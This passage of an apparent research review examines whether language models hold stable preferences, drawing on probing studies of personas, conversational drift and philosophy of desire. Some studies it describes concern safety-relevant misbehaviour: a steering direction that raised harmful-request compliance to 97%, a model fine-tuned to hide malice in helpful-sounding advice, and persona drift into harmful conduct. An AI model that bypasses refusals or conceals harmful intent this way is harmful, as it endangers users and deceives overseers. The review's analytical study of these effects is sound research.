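Gilg and colleagues changed the persona by putting a paragraph of instructions before each task. The prompt for their cruel character, Damien Kross, describes cruelty as an end in itself and constructive tasks as disgusting. They then repeated their comparison of about 500 harmful requests with their harmless versions, again applying the assistant's probe at the end of a supplied reply.

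Under the default assistant, Gemma's readouts were 4.52 points higher for the harmless requests than for the harmful ones. Under the Damien Kross persona, they were 1.15 points higher for the harmful ones. When the text encoder received the same persona prompt, its probe still scored the harmless requests higher, but the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01.

However, the encoder's gap did shrink by more than two thirds, probably in part because putting the same paragraph in front of every request makes the texts more alike. That would shrink the gap for any probe that reads the whole text. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that an evaluation has changed, and only the reversal is a result the encoder could not reproduce.

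The reversal for harmful requests appeared only in Gemma, at one of the two positions. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap narrowed without changing sign. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, its readouts for true and false statements also reversed at the end of the user's message, favouring false statements by 1.84 standard deviations. Qwen's readouts for left-wing and right-wing statements reversed between a Democrat and a Republican persona, while Gemma's separated the two kinds of statement clearly under the Democrat persona but hardly at all under the Republican one.

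These prompts state outright what the character likes, so the readouts might only reflect a match between the prompt and the task. Gilg and colleagues checked this with much smaller changes. They gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence to make the character either fascinated by TED talks on AI or painfully bored by them. Both versions mention the topic, so the mention cannot explain a difference. When they compared the two versions, the probe ranked the task on that topic first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. By chance, it would rank first in about one case in 50.

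They also wrote prompts that give the character one reason to like a task and another to dislike it. In one, the character loves maths but finds cheese tedious, and the task is a maths problem about cheese. Changes in the readout correlated with changes in choice at 0.88. The prompt does not specify how to weigh maths against cheese, so the weighting has to come from the model, and the readout follows the result. This is hard to explain if the probe only detects words shared by the prompt and the task.

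### How much transfers from one persona to another

Predicting a persona's utilities task by task is more demanding than comparing the averages for harmful and harmless requests. The assistant's probe scored 0.243 on the evil persona's utilities. A probe that reproduced the assistant's utilities perfectly, regardless of persona, would have scored −0.146, which is the correlation between the assistant's utilities and the evil persona's.

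The readouts therefore moved towards the evil persona's preferences, but not very far. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance. If the scores follow bell curves, the probe would identify the task the evil persona values more in 58% of random pairs. Guessing would be right in 50% of pairs, and predicting from the assistant's own utilities would be right in 45%.

A positive correlation doesn't even require the readouts to reflect mainly the evil persona. Put both sets of utilities on the same scale and suppose that

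readout = 1.00 × assistant's utility + 0.39 × evil persona's utility

This mixture also correlates with the evil persona's utilities at 0.243, although the assistant's preferences dominate it.

Gilg and colleagues found signs of such mixing. They trained a separate probe on each of six personas other than the assistant and applied it while the model played each of the others. On average, a probe's readouts correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on, and at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing.

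Something evidently persists when the persona changes, but it doesn't seem to be a single set of assistant preferences beneath every role. If it were, a probe trained on, say, the slacker should give readouts that lean towards the assistant's preferences. In 28 of 30 pairs, the readouts resembled the training persona's preferences more closely than the assistant's. Gilg and colleagues then removed the part of the readouts that the training persona and the active persona could explain. The remainder resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's, and two other personas came about equally close.

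A simpler explanation is that the probes partly detect content. A probe trained on the mathematician persona learns to detect mathematics, so it would still respond to a maths problem when the model plays a slacker. Gilg and colleagues found no preference that stayed the same across personas. They could have missed a weak one shared by most personas, because they tested mainly for the assistant's.

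The best evidence for a shared direction comes from training on several personas at once. Training on four personas instead of one, with the number of tasks held at 2,000, raised the average correlation with a left-out persona from 0.49 to 0.71. Features that suit only one persona are less useful to a regression that has to fit four. But part of the improvement may arise because a set of four personas is more likely to include one that resembles the left-out persona.

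Unlike prompting, training changes a model's weights, and the results there are mixed. Gilg and colleagues used eleven existing versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained to have a particular character, such as a sarcastic or poetic one. The original model's probe predicted every character's utilities better than the original model's own utilities did. For one version trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, the original model's utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the character's, while the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.25. The probe's results use the best of five layers for each character, which slightly overstates its accuracy.

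On Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona that chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. Each persona's probe predicted that persona's own utilities well, with correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist, but neither probe transferred to the other persona. The assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe with the assistant's utilities at 0.05. The researchers suggest that a smaller model may represent different preferences in one shared space, while a larger one represents them separately. The two experiments also used different architectures and training methods, so model size is only one possible cause of the difference in transfer.

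In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the current version, they claim only that "some preference information transfers" between the prompted personas they tested, which better describes correlations like 0.243.

### Readouts that flip during a conversation

A persona can also develop gradually, without any instruction to adopt one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed readouts of truth over several turns. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and ran Gemma-3-27B on each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in and once with "No". They trained a probe to separate the factual answers from the others when nothing came before the question. They then put a conversation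 in front of new questions and applied the same probe. Their measure is

margin = Σ ( readout of the factual answer − readout of the other answer )

which is positive if the probe still separates the answers correctly and negative if it has them the wrong way round.

In the simplest conversation, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answers. After two examples, the margin for ordinary scientific facts was negative. The margin for a second direction, trained on ethical questions, also turned negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that both directions had been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give. For an assistant, that is normally the true or ethical answer, so the training data did not separate the expected answer from the true or ethical one. A preference probe trained only on the default assistant carries the same risk.

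They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, which produced a truth direction that held up under this trick. With it, they tested two longer conversations that other models or people had written. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Readouts for general scientific facts stayed much as they were, but the margin for questions on the conversation's own topic turned negative. The model's answers changed too:

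| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

If the direction had stopped tracking truth, the readouts for general facts should also have gone wrong, as they did on opposite day. They did not, so it is more likely that the direction still tracked truth and the model had come to represent particular claims differently. The noise hypothesis predicts that readouts stay steady while answers change, but here the readouts changed with the answers.

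The model's role appears to affect the readouts more than the topic does. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readouts shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was arguing. They changed very little when the model wrote a story, at the user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model represents whatever fits its current role, and they doubt that its underlying knowledge changes. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so readouts do not necessarily become steadier as models grow.

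The study covers only a few conversations and mainly concerns truth. Lampinen and colleagues also took their readouts after the answer was in the text, so these readouts cannot have caused it. In separate steering experiments, the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared truth readouts from models playing historical figures. It used false claims that the figure's contemporaries believed and false claims on the same topics that they would have rejected. Since all the claims are false, higher readouts for the ones people once believed would point to an effect of the role. A preference study could measure a role's effect more precisely by making the same comparison between policies that a persona would support and policies on the same topic that it would not.

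The accompanying post, *When role playing do models believe what they say*, compares role-play with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. In one exchange, a model playing a historical figure backed down when challenged about the luminiferous aether, a medium that physicists once thought carried light. A model with emergent misalignment stood by its false claims about half the time, and this kind of training shifted the truth representation broadly. Training may therefore change a model's representations more deeply than a prompt does. That would fit the failed transfer to the fine-tuned sadist, although that result concerns preferences rather than truth.

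### Directions that change with the persona

Lampinen and colleagues held the direction fixed in their experiments. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* instead recomputed the direction under each persona, for traits such as assertiveness. The vector for a trait depended on the persona, in ways that were consistent across traits.

The differences between these vectors corresponded to differences in how steering changed behaviour and in how well probes worked, which would not happen if the vectors were interchangeable. A difference between vectors alone proves little, since Braun found vectors with low cosine similarity that had similar average effects.

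Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, examined how directions relate to one another. They gave eight models a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. Under each instruction, they built 33 axes from pairs of opposite words, including one from bad to good and one from conservative to liberal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between these two axes was close to zero with no persona, 0.39 with the liberal persona and −0.47 with the conservative one.

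The changes resemble real differences between partisans. Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple word-vector models on liberal and on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, then compared the axes in the two sets of texts. The differences between the texts correlated with the differences between the two personas at 0.64 on average across the eight models. The axes also predicted behaviour. When the researchers steered Llama along one axis while it rated words on another, the cosines between axes under the active persona predicted the changes in its ratings better than the opposing persona's cosines did (0.59 against 0.44 for the liberal, 0.74 against 0.57 for the conservative).

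If the angle between "good" and "liberal" changes with the persona, at least one of the two directions has moved. A fixed probe could then go wrong because the direction it reads no longer means the same thing. To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and for moral acceptability on uncontroversial statements with no persona, then applied them under both personas. Accuracy on new uncontroversial statements stayed high, except that one truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

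The results differed for contested statements. For actions that conservatives would be expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the type of probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one. The same directions therefore kept working on statements both sides agree about, but their readouts reversed with the persona on contested ones. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar difference between general facts and statements about the topic of the conversation.

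This is close to what the context-relative hypothesis predicts. The readouts moved systematically on issues that the one-sentence prompt never mentioned. A simple form of the absence hypothesis, in which the model only continues the wording of the prompt, does not easily explain this. However, a model can represent what conservatives find acceptable without sharing their view, just as it can recognise the author's party in Tam's tweets. Kozlowski and colleagues also read the activations at the last token before the answer, where the model may already be computing the persona's reply.

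Anyone applying a preference probe across contexts should include anchor items for the same reason. For the car question, these could be options the assistant and the taxi driver are likely to agree on, such as preferring a repaired bridge to a collapsed one. If the anchor readouts stay about the same while the readout for closing the centre drops, the probe is probably still working and the evaluation has changed. If the anchor readouts are wrong too, the researcher needs a new probe for that persona.

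### Components that prompted and unprompted values share

Some things stay the same when a prompt assigns a model a value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values a model expresses by default with those it expresses because a prompt tells it to. They collected replies to 26,334 real user queries, with and without an instruction to prioritise one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. For each value, they subtracted the average activation of replies that did not express it from the average of replies that did. This gave each value one vector for unprompted replies and one for prompted replies.

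The two vectors for a value partly overlap. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that lies along the other and steered with the remainder. The table shows how much steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on a six-point values questionnaire, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Source of the vector | Whole vector | After removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
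| Unprompted replies | 1.74 | 0.47 |
| Prompted replies | 2.21 | 1.62 |

Without the overlap, the unprompted vector lost nearly three quarters of its effect, so most of that effect seems to depend on a component also involved in prompted replies. The comparison is rough, because removing the overlap also shortens the vector, and a shorter vector has less effect whatever it represents. The shared components seem to concern values, since their arrangement roughly matched the standard psychological theory of the ten values, in which benevolence lies near universalism and opposite achievement. The components that differed showed no such arrangement.

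Han and colleagues found a shared way of representing values, which is a weaker finding than a shared preference would be. Their vectors separate text that expresses security from text that does not, and a model needs that distinction whether it prioritizes security by default or because of an instruction. Similarly, two people can mean the same thing by "security" and still disagree about how much it matters.

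The prompted vectors also contain a component unrelated to any particular value. When Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Steering along their common direction, together with prompts that encouraged compliance, raised the success rate of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B from 13.3% to 97.2% on one test. A persona prompt may therefore shift readouts partly because it is an instruction. Researchers should compare it with a prompt of similar length that is unrelated to the items. Gilg and colleagues came close to this comparison with Aura, a persona that claims to have inner experience and has no particular liking for harm. On harmful requests, Aura narrowed the gap without reversing it.

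### A secret choice in a guessing game

Some evidence seems to show that models keep nothing stable internally even during a single conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model secretly choose one of ten numbers, or one of ten entities such as animals, and answer yes/no questions from a second model trying to guess it. After every turn, they asked the model to name its target in a separate copy of the conversation, so the main conversation contained no record of the question. Their drift rate is the number of times the named target changed, divided by the number of turns.

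| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

For most models, the target changed at least once in every conversation. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero for these runs, so sampling is unlikely to be the main cause.

They describe their measurements as the model's internal belief state, but they obtained them by questioning the model, not by reading its activations. The results allow at least two explanations. The model may never have chosen a target, in which case each side question would prompt it to name one that fits the conversation so far. Or it may have represented a target when it agreed to choose, and the side question failed to elicit it. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by training a probe on conversations in which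 the text states the target, then applying it to conversations in which the target is secret.

If the model never chose a number, its answers in the game imply a commitment that does not exist. The same conclusion does not follow for values. A secret number is arbitrary, so the model has to carry it from one turn to the next, whereas a standing preference is stored in the weights and can produce the same evaluation anew each time. Models can carry some hidden states forward, as Berg and Kaiser showed by altering a model's cache and changing its later choice. Training can also improve persistence. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for the ten targets close to their initial values, its drift rate on numbers fell from 37% to 14%.

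### Whether the default assistant has stable values

Defenders of the noise hypothesis can reply that an evil persona's preferences are not evidence about the assistant's. An actor who plays a murderer has not changed his views on murder. They would say that each persona has one preference on a matter, that wording adds noise to how it is expressed, and that the default assistant's preferences are the ones of interest. The noise hypothesis would then apply to variation within a persona, and the context-relative hypothesis to variation between personas.

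Some of the evidence supports this. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", its utilities for 200 tasks correlated at 0.975 with its utilities without a persona prompt. But the two conditions are so similar that this is nearly another paraphrase test, and fitting utilities averages out much of the variation between choices. In Kozlowski and colleagues' experiment, a helpful-assistant prompt changed the relation between "liberal" and "good" much less than the partisan prompts did.

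A model can also move away from its default persona without being asked to adopt another. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction, found in several models, that measures how far a model is operating as its default assistant. Movement away from the assistant end predicts "persona drift", in which the model starts to behave in harmful or bizarre ways that are out of character. Long conversations like those that Lampinen and colleagues replayed might cause such drift, although that study did not measure positions on this axis. If they do, the model could fail to express the assistant's values, even if those values were stable, because it was no longer acting as the assistant.

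The reply risks becoming impossible to refute. If a researcher counts every change of preference as a change of persona, the assistant's preferences are stable by definition. For instance, Trhlik and colleagues found that choices shifted between writing tasks without any persona in the prompt. A researcher could easily say afterwards that a model writing a video script is no longer quite the assistant.

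To avoid this, the researcher needs a measure of persona that does not depend on the preference being tested. Position on the assistant axis could work if the axis was fitted without any data about traffic policy. The researcher would ask the car question in many wordings and after many unrelated conversations, record the position each time, and compare runs with nearly the same position. If the preference readouts agree across those runs and differ only when the position changes, that is good evidence that the assistant has a stable preference on the question. If they vary just as much among runs with the same position, drift away from the assistant persona does not explain the variation.

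## Deciding whether a stable representation is a preference

Suppose the tests on the car question all favour the noise hypothesis. Over 100 wordings, the readout for closing city centres to cars is favourable and hardly varies. It predicts the model's behaviour better than a text encoder does, and changing it changes the model's answer. Yet the model agrees with only 80 of the 100 wordings. Whether the model prefers closing the centres then depends on what a preference is, and philosophers disagree about that.

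On dispositional accounts, a preference is a pattern in what someone does and would do. On representational accounts, it is an internal state that plays a certain role. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever preferences make the best sense of it as a whole. Much of this literature is about belief, and some of it does not apply to preferences.

### Preference as a pattern of behaviour

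Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a dispositional account of belief. On his view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to call them hideous if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for liking them. This pattern must hold robustly across many situations, but it doesn't matter what kind of brain or program produces it. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains why she behaves as she does, but being an extravert consists in behaving and reacting that way.

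Preferences fit this account at least as well as beliefs do. A preference for closing city centres to cars would include tendencies to agree with the proposal, to choose traffic plans that contain it, and to suggest it when someone asks how to reduce pollution. The readout is not part of this pattern of tendencies. It may help explain the pattern, and so help predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet, but a steady readout without the behaviour would not be a preference.

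Schwitzgebel counts conscious feelings among the dispositions that make up belief, and thinks that a system with no experiences could be a borderline believer at best. Since he expects no agreement on whether AI systems are conscious, he proposes the term "belief*" for a pattern of dispositions that excludes experience. One condition is that the model would consistently output the proposition when asked about it directly, and another is that it would often do so when the proposition bears on other text it is producing. A researcher could define "preference*" in the same way.

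A model that agrees with 80 wordings out of 100 is not very consistent. Schwitzgebel treats mixed patterns as in-between cases, in which attributing the belief is neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. But answers to direct questions are only one part of the pattern. If the model chose the plan with the closure in 98 of 100 comparisons, its irregular answers to a survey question would matter little. There would be little reason to attribute a preference if its choices between plans were irregular too. A researcher who accepts this account should therefore test more kinds of behaviour before probing more layers. The results could easily be mixed, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that steering could change a model's reported attitude to risk without changing its decisions.

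The dispositions also hold only if nothing interferes. Someone who finds dungarees hideous may keep quiet in front of a friend who has just bought some. She may even wear them to put off an unwelcome suitor, which Schwitzgebel counts as part of having the belief. On the dispositional account, a model could prefer the closure even though its answers vary, as long as some interference explains the 20 disagreements.

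### Whether wording is like packing

Philosophers have studied simpler cases in which something has a disposition but does not show it. Mark Johnston, in *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992), observed that a glass with protective packing is still fragile, even though it would not break when struck. The packing masks the disposition. Alexander Bird made a similar point in *Dispositions and Antidotes* (1998). A poison is still lethal even if the person who swallowed it took the antidote in time.

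A defender of the noise hypothesis can say that the model is disposed to agree with closing city centres and that the word "motorists" masks this disposition. Alternatively, the model may be disposed to agree when a sentence presents the policy as town planning, but not when it presents the policy from the driver's side. This would be a conditional preference, as the context-relative hypothesis predicts. In the same way, salt dissolves in water but not in olive oil, and nobody would say that the oil masks its solubility in water, because water is one of the conditions under which salt dissolves.

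Packing absorbs the blow and leaves the glass itself unchanged. The evaluation that the model makes as it reads is a better counterpart to the glass than the weights are, because no prompt changes the weights, so every wording would count as a mask. The word "motorists" works like packing if the evaluation stays favourable and the word acts on a later step, but it is not a mask if it makes the evaluation itself unfavourable.

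Packing can mask a glass's fragility, but people can recognise packing before anyone drops the glass. Without an independent check like this, almost anything could count as fragile, because one could say that a steel ball's hardness masks its fragility. The same problem arises with preferences. If a model agrees with 50 wordings and disagrees with 50, a researcher can claim that it is disposed to agree and that half the wordings mask this, or claim the reverse with equal justification. Researchers should therefore name the masking features, such as double negatives, in advance, and then test whether removing them makes answers more consistent on policies they have not yet examined.

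The analogy is weakest in treating wording like packing that can be removed from a glass, since every question has to be worded somehow. The "plain" version of the car question is only the version that people find most ordinary, and it may not reveal the model's preference undisturbed. The researcher can partly get round this by using tasks with no proposal to agree with, such as drawing up a street plan for a town or choosing between two budgets of which only one pays for barriers. If the model's behaviour in these tasks matches the steady readout, the researcher has an independent reason to treat the 20 disagreements as exceptions.

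Misreading is a different kind of excuse. A model that takes an awkward sentence to mean its opposite has not responded to the question it was asked, so its answer is not evidence about its preference, just as swinging a hammer at a glass and missing doesn't test whether the glass is fragile.

A persona prompt might also be a mask. Schwitzgebel sets aside the case of someone preparing to play a character who loves plaid dungarees, because his unusual behaviour does not show what he believes. The same reasoning would apply to a model playing a taxi driver if its own evaluation stayed the same during the performance. In Gemma-3-27B, however, the readouts shifted somewhat towards the persona's preferences, so the prompt changed more than the model's behaviour.

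### Preference as an internal state

On representational accounts, a preference is a state inside the system that stands for something and has the right effects. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, count Butlin's chapter *Desire in AI* among the works that use this approach to argue that language models can have something like desires. According to the chapter's summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, many AI systems learn by reinforcement, and similar kinds of learning are associated with desire in people and animals. A model's training is therefore relevant, as well as its current activations. In OLMo-2-32B, for instance, valence came to influence choices mainly through training on preferred replies.

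This kind of account most easily allows a system to have a preference even when its answers vary, because it treats the state and the answer as separate. But the state must normally influence what the system does, so a direction that changes choices only when a researcher steers along it would not qualify as a preference.

Researchers should look for what Gilg and colleagues call an evaluative representation, which represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A descriptive representation represents some other property. For example, a model can represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. To count as evaluative, a direction has to predict what the model prefers, respond differently to a task when the model's evaluation of it changes, and change the model's choices when a researcher steers along it.

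Researchers looking for stability can easily overlook the requirement that the direction respond to changes. If the readout for closing city centres stayed at 0.6 whatever the model was told, they could not tell whether it measured a firm preference or nothing relevant. The test must therefore include a change that should alter the preference, such as telling the model that in one city the closure would cut off the only hospital. A good readout drops when this fact is added but stays steady when only the wording changes.

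Philosophers have also proposed criteria for whether a model's internal states represent anything, and whether they are beliefs. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) requires that a state carry information about a property, that the model use this information, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for belief, which Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) summarises as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The table gives a possible counterpart of each for preference.

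| Criterion | For a belief | For a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state varies with the facts | The state varies with what the model chooses |
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the system should know the answer | No direct counterpart |
| Coherence | A statement and its negation get opposite verdicts | Closing and opening the centres get opposite verdicts, and rankings do not run in circles |
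| Uniformity | One kind of state does the job in many subjects | One kind of state does the job for traffic, health and other matters |
| Use | The state guides what the model writes | The state guides what the model chooses |
| Misrepresentation | The state can be false | Depends on whether the state describes or instructs |

Information, uniformity and use carry over with little change. Coherence carries over only in part, because desires can conflict without any mistake. A smoker may want both a cigarette and to give up, whereas someone who believes both a statement and its negation has made a mistake. The coherence requirement applies to the overall preference the system forms after weighing its desires. A probe might detect only one of these desires, such as a liking for quiet streets, so its readouts could be steady while the overall preference varied.

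Accuracy is the hardest criterion to apply, because a preference for car-free centres has no agreed truth to match. Using the model's own answers as the standard would rule out any case in which the readout is right and the answer is wrong, which is the case that interests a defender of the noise hypothesis. A better standard might be the choice that the model makes under good conditions. The researcher could show it two wordings that it answered differently, let it reason about whether they mean the same, and ask for one answer to both. If it settled on "agree" whichever wording came first, and did so for most of the conflicting pairs, that would be a reason to treat the disagreements as errors. This standard is still imperfect, because comparing two wordings is itself a new context and the model may favour whichever answer sounds more reasonable.

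It is also unclear what it would mean for a preference to misrepresent something. In *Directive Content*, also listed on PhilPeople, Butlin asks what determines whether a representation instructs a system to act or describes the action as having a certain value. A description can be false, as when someone expects to enjoy a cake and doesn't, whereas an instruction can't be false but the system can fail to carry it out. If the readout is an instruction to support the closure, the 20 disagreements are failures to carry it out. If it describes the closure as good, the model may answer "disagree" for reasons unrelated to its readout, such as politeness to a driver.

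Steering alone does not show whether a representation acts as an instruction to choose something or as a description of it as good, because both can change a choice. Predictions about other people can help distinguish them, because an instruction should mainly affect the system's own choice, while a description should also affect what it expects others to choose. When Berg and Kaiser steered passages about an imaginary zone, the model's predictions about another visitor changed at least as much as its own choice, which fits a description better than an instruction.

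### From a direction to an attitude

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to identify more than the concepts active in a network. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know whether the model believes a proposition or has it as a goal. A model might represent that a certain group often fails to get loans in either way, and the consequences would be very different.

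A readout for the car question has the same limitation. A favourable number might mean that the model wants city centres closed, believes that most people want them closed, or expects the user to approve. Philosophers call wanting and believing propositional attitudes because each is directed at something that could be true. To tell which attitude a state is, the researcher has to see how it combines with other states. Friedman and Duede quote one condition for desire from earlier work, that a system that desires something is disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true.

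A researcher could test for that condition by telling the model that a new by-law will close the centre to cars only if the council rejects motion 12. A model that wants the closure should then advise against the motion, even though motion 12 does not mention cars, whereas a model that merely associates car-free centres with approving language has no reason to. A readout that predicts this advice across many invented by-laws would be much better evidence of a desire than one that predicts agreement.

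Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can make such fine distinctions. They give the example of acceptance, in which someone acts on a claim without believing it, as when a lawyer accepts for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent. Acceptance guides behaviour, applies to many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so it meets most of the criteria for belief. It can be distinguished from belief only by comparing contexts, because acceptance depends on what is at stake in a situation and belief is not supposed to. They conclude that researchers need to observe behaviour in many settings, and that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

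The argument is convincing against a probe trained and tested on one set of prompts. A model could accept a preference just while doing one task, as the lawyer accepts her client's innocence, and the probe would not distinguish this from actually having the preference. But researchers can apply a probe in many settings and change the stakes between them. The readouts, along with the behaviour, would then be part of the evidence across contexts that Friedman and Duede ask for.

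Chalmers also notes that desires have no obvious absolute scale of strength, so utility may only make sense as a comparison between options. A readout of 0.6 for closing the centres therefore indicates that the model favours closing them only if the readout for leaving them open is lower. This is another reason to ask models to choose between policies, since asking whether they agree with a single policy requires a zero point that the probe does not supply.

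### Preference as the best interpretation

Interpretationists ask which beliefs and desires make the best sense of a system's behaviour as a whole. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds in the writings of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson the idea that people have exactly the desires an ideal interpreter would judge them to have, so no further fact could show that the interpreter was wrong.

Interpretationists disagree about what evidence the interpreter may use. Chalmers contrasts Davidson, who restricted the evidence to behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed all the physical facts about the person. A language model's activations are among the physical facts about it, so readouts of them count as evidence on Lewis's version but not on Davidson's. A follower of Davidson could still use readouts to guess how the model would behave in untested situations.

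Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to ChatGPT. According to Beckmann and Butlin, they look for attributions that predict behaviour accurately, cover a lot of it, and are simple enough to use. The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity matters when answers are scattered, as a calculation with the 100 wordings shows. Recording each answer as "agree" or "disagree" takes 100 bits. An interpreter who says that the model favours the closure, with 20 exceptions, still needs about 69 bits to specify the exceptions, because there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 wordings out of 100.

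Attributing a preference to the model shortens the record by almost a third, but stating that the model answers "agree" four times in five shortens it by the same amount without mentioning a preference. The attribution is worth making only if it also predicts other things, such as choices between street plans. If it does, an interpretationist can accept that the model prefers the closure and treat the scatter in its answers as what the best interpretation leaves unexplained.

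If all 20 exceptions are wordings that present the policy from the driver's side, one extra clause in the interpretation would replace the 69 bits, and the interpreter should prefer the conditional version. For an interpretationist, deciding between noise and context-relative preference therefore means choosing between a simple account that makes mistakes and a slightly longer one that makes fewer.

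A different interpretation may be better than either. Goldstein and Lederman propose that in conversation ChatGPT shows desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with goals supplied by the prompt. If so, the model might have no preference about traffic. It would agree with the closure when a town planner asks and disagree when a driver asks, because it wants to help both. The stable value beneath its variable answers would be helping the person asking. To test this, a researcher can keep the driver's wording but state that the user is a planner collecting examples of drivers' arguments. If the model then agrees with the closure, its earlier answer probably depended on who seemed to be asking.

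Interpretationists do not expect one internal state for each attitude. In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) argues that someone can have a belief, in the sense in which people attribute beliefs to each other, without a matching state of the kind cognitive scientists posit, and can have such a state without the matching belief. The same could be true of preferences. One model might support car-free centres in everything it writes although no probe finds a common direction, because different parts of the network produce the same verdict in different contexts. Another might have a steady favourable readout that explains little of its behaviour. An interpretationist or a dispositionalist would attribute a preference to the first model because its behaviour is consistent, but a representationalist would want to know more about the internal states of both.

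In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine internal representations and dispositions to act separately, and researchers would do well to report preferences the same way. If a model has a steady readout, suitable effects on choice and consistent behaviour, there is good reason to attribute a preference to it on all three accounts. If only some of these are present, researchers should state which, because readers with different views of preference will draw different conclusions.

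### From recurring activations to a standing preference

Probes detect only active states, whereas a standing preference would lie in the weights, where Chalmers also places lasting attitudes. Inferring a standing preference from active states requires explaining why the same state keeps returning. Separate conversations share no activations, so if the model evaluates the closure favourably in all of them, the cause must lie in what they share, namely the weights and the content of the question.

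The argument works only if the runs are separate. Within a conversation, the model can copy an evaluation from its own earlier activations. Beckmann and Butlin demonstrated this with a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They moved the stored activations at the model's earlier replies along the assistant axis and left the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a ghost in the machine with the original activations and a language model with the altered ones. They call the experiment preliminary, and it used one conversation. Even so, 50 consistent readouts from a single conversation may reflect one early state that the model carried forward.

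The number of contexts also limits how much recurrence can prove. If the readout is favourable in all of n independent contexts, the largest share p of contexts in which it could be unfavourable, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 200 contexts, p is 1.5%. But if the 200 runs come from only 20 kinds of context, and runs of the same kind always agree, the effective sample size is 20 and p rises to 14%. The result also applies only to contexts like those in the sample, so 200 polite conversations with the default assistant provide no information about what happens when the model writes a novel.

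Recurrence shows that the weights contain some lasting disposition, but that disposition may not be a preference. The weights also contain a disposition to follow "once upon a" with "time", which nobody would call a preference. Similarly, the model may only be reproducing an association in the training text between favourable words and descriptions of car-free centres. An invented case can help separate association from evaluation. Suppose a prompt describes "dravons", noisy and smoky delivery carts that exist in no other text, and asks whether a town should ban them from its centre. A model that values quiet and clean centres should evaluate the ban favourably, while a model that has only learned which words go with car-free centres has much less basis for doing so, although "noisy" and "smoky" carry associations of their own.

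A model can genuinely evaluate a policy without having a stored preference about it. Someone who has never considered whether she would rather live above a bakery or a fire station will form a preference for the bakery when asked, and would form the same one next month, because she has long disliked sirens. Likewise, a model may hold lasting values about noise, safety and convenience, and work out its view of each traffic policy only when asked.

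A researcher can distinguish a preference for a policy itself from one derived from other considerations by changing the facts that the derived preference would depend on. If every car in a city were silent, clean and unable to hit anyone, a preference for car-free centres derived from noise, pollution and safety should weaken or disappear, while a preference for car-free centres as such should survive. If the first result is more common, researchers should expect to find stable values in general considerations like these, and views on particular policies may be less stable.

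### Who would hold the preference

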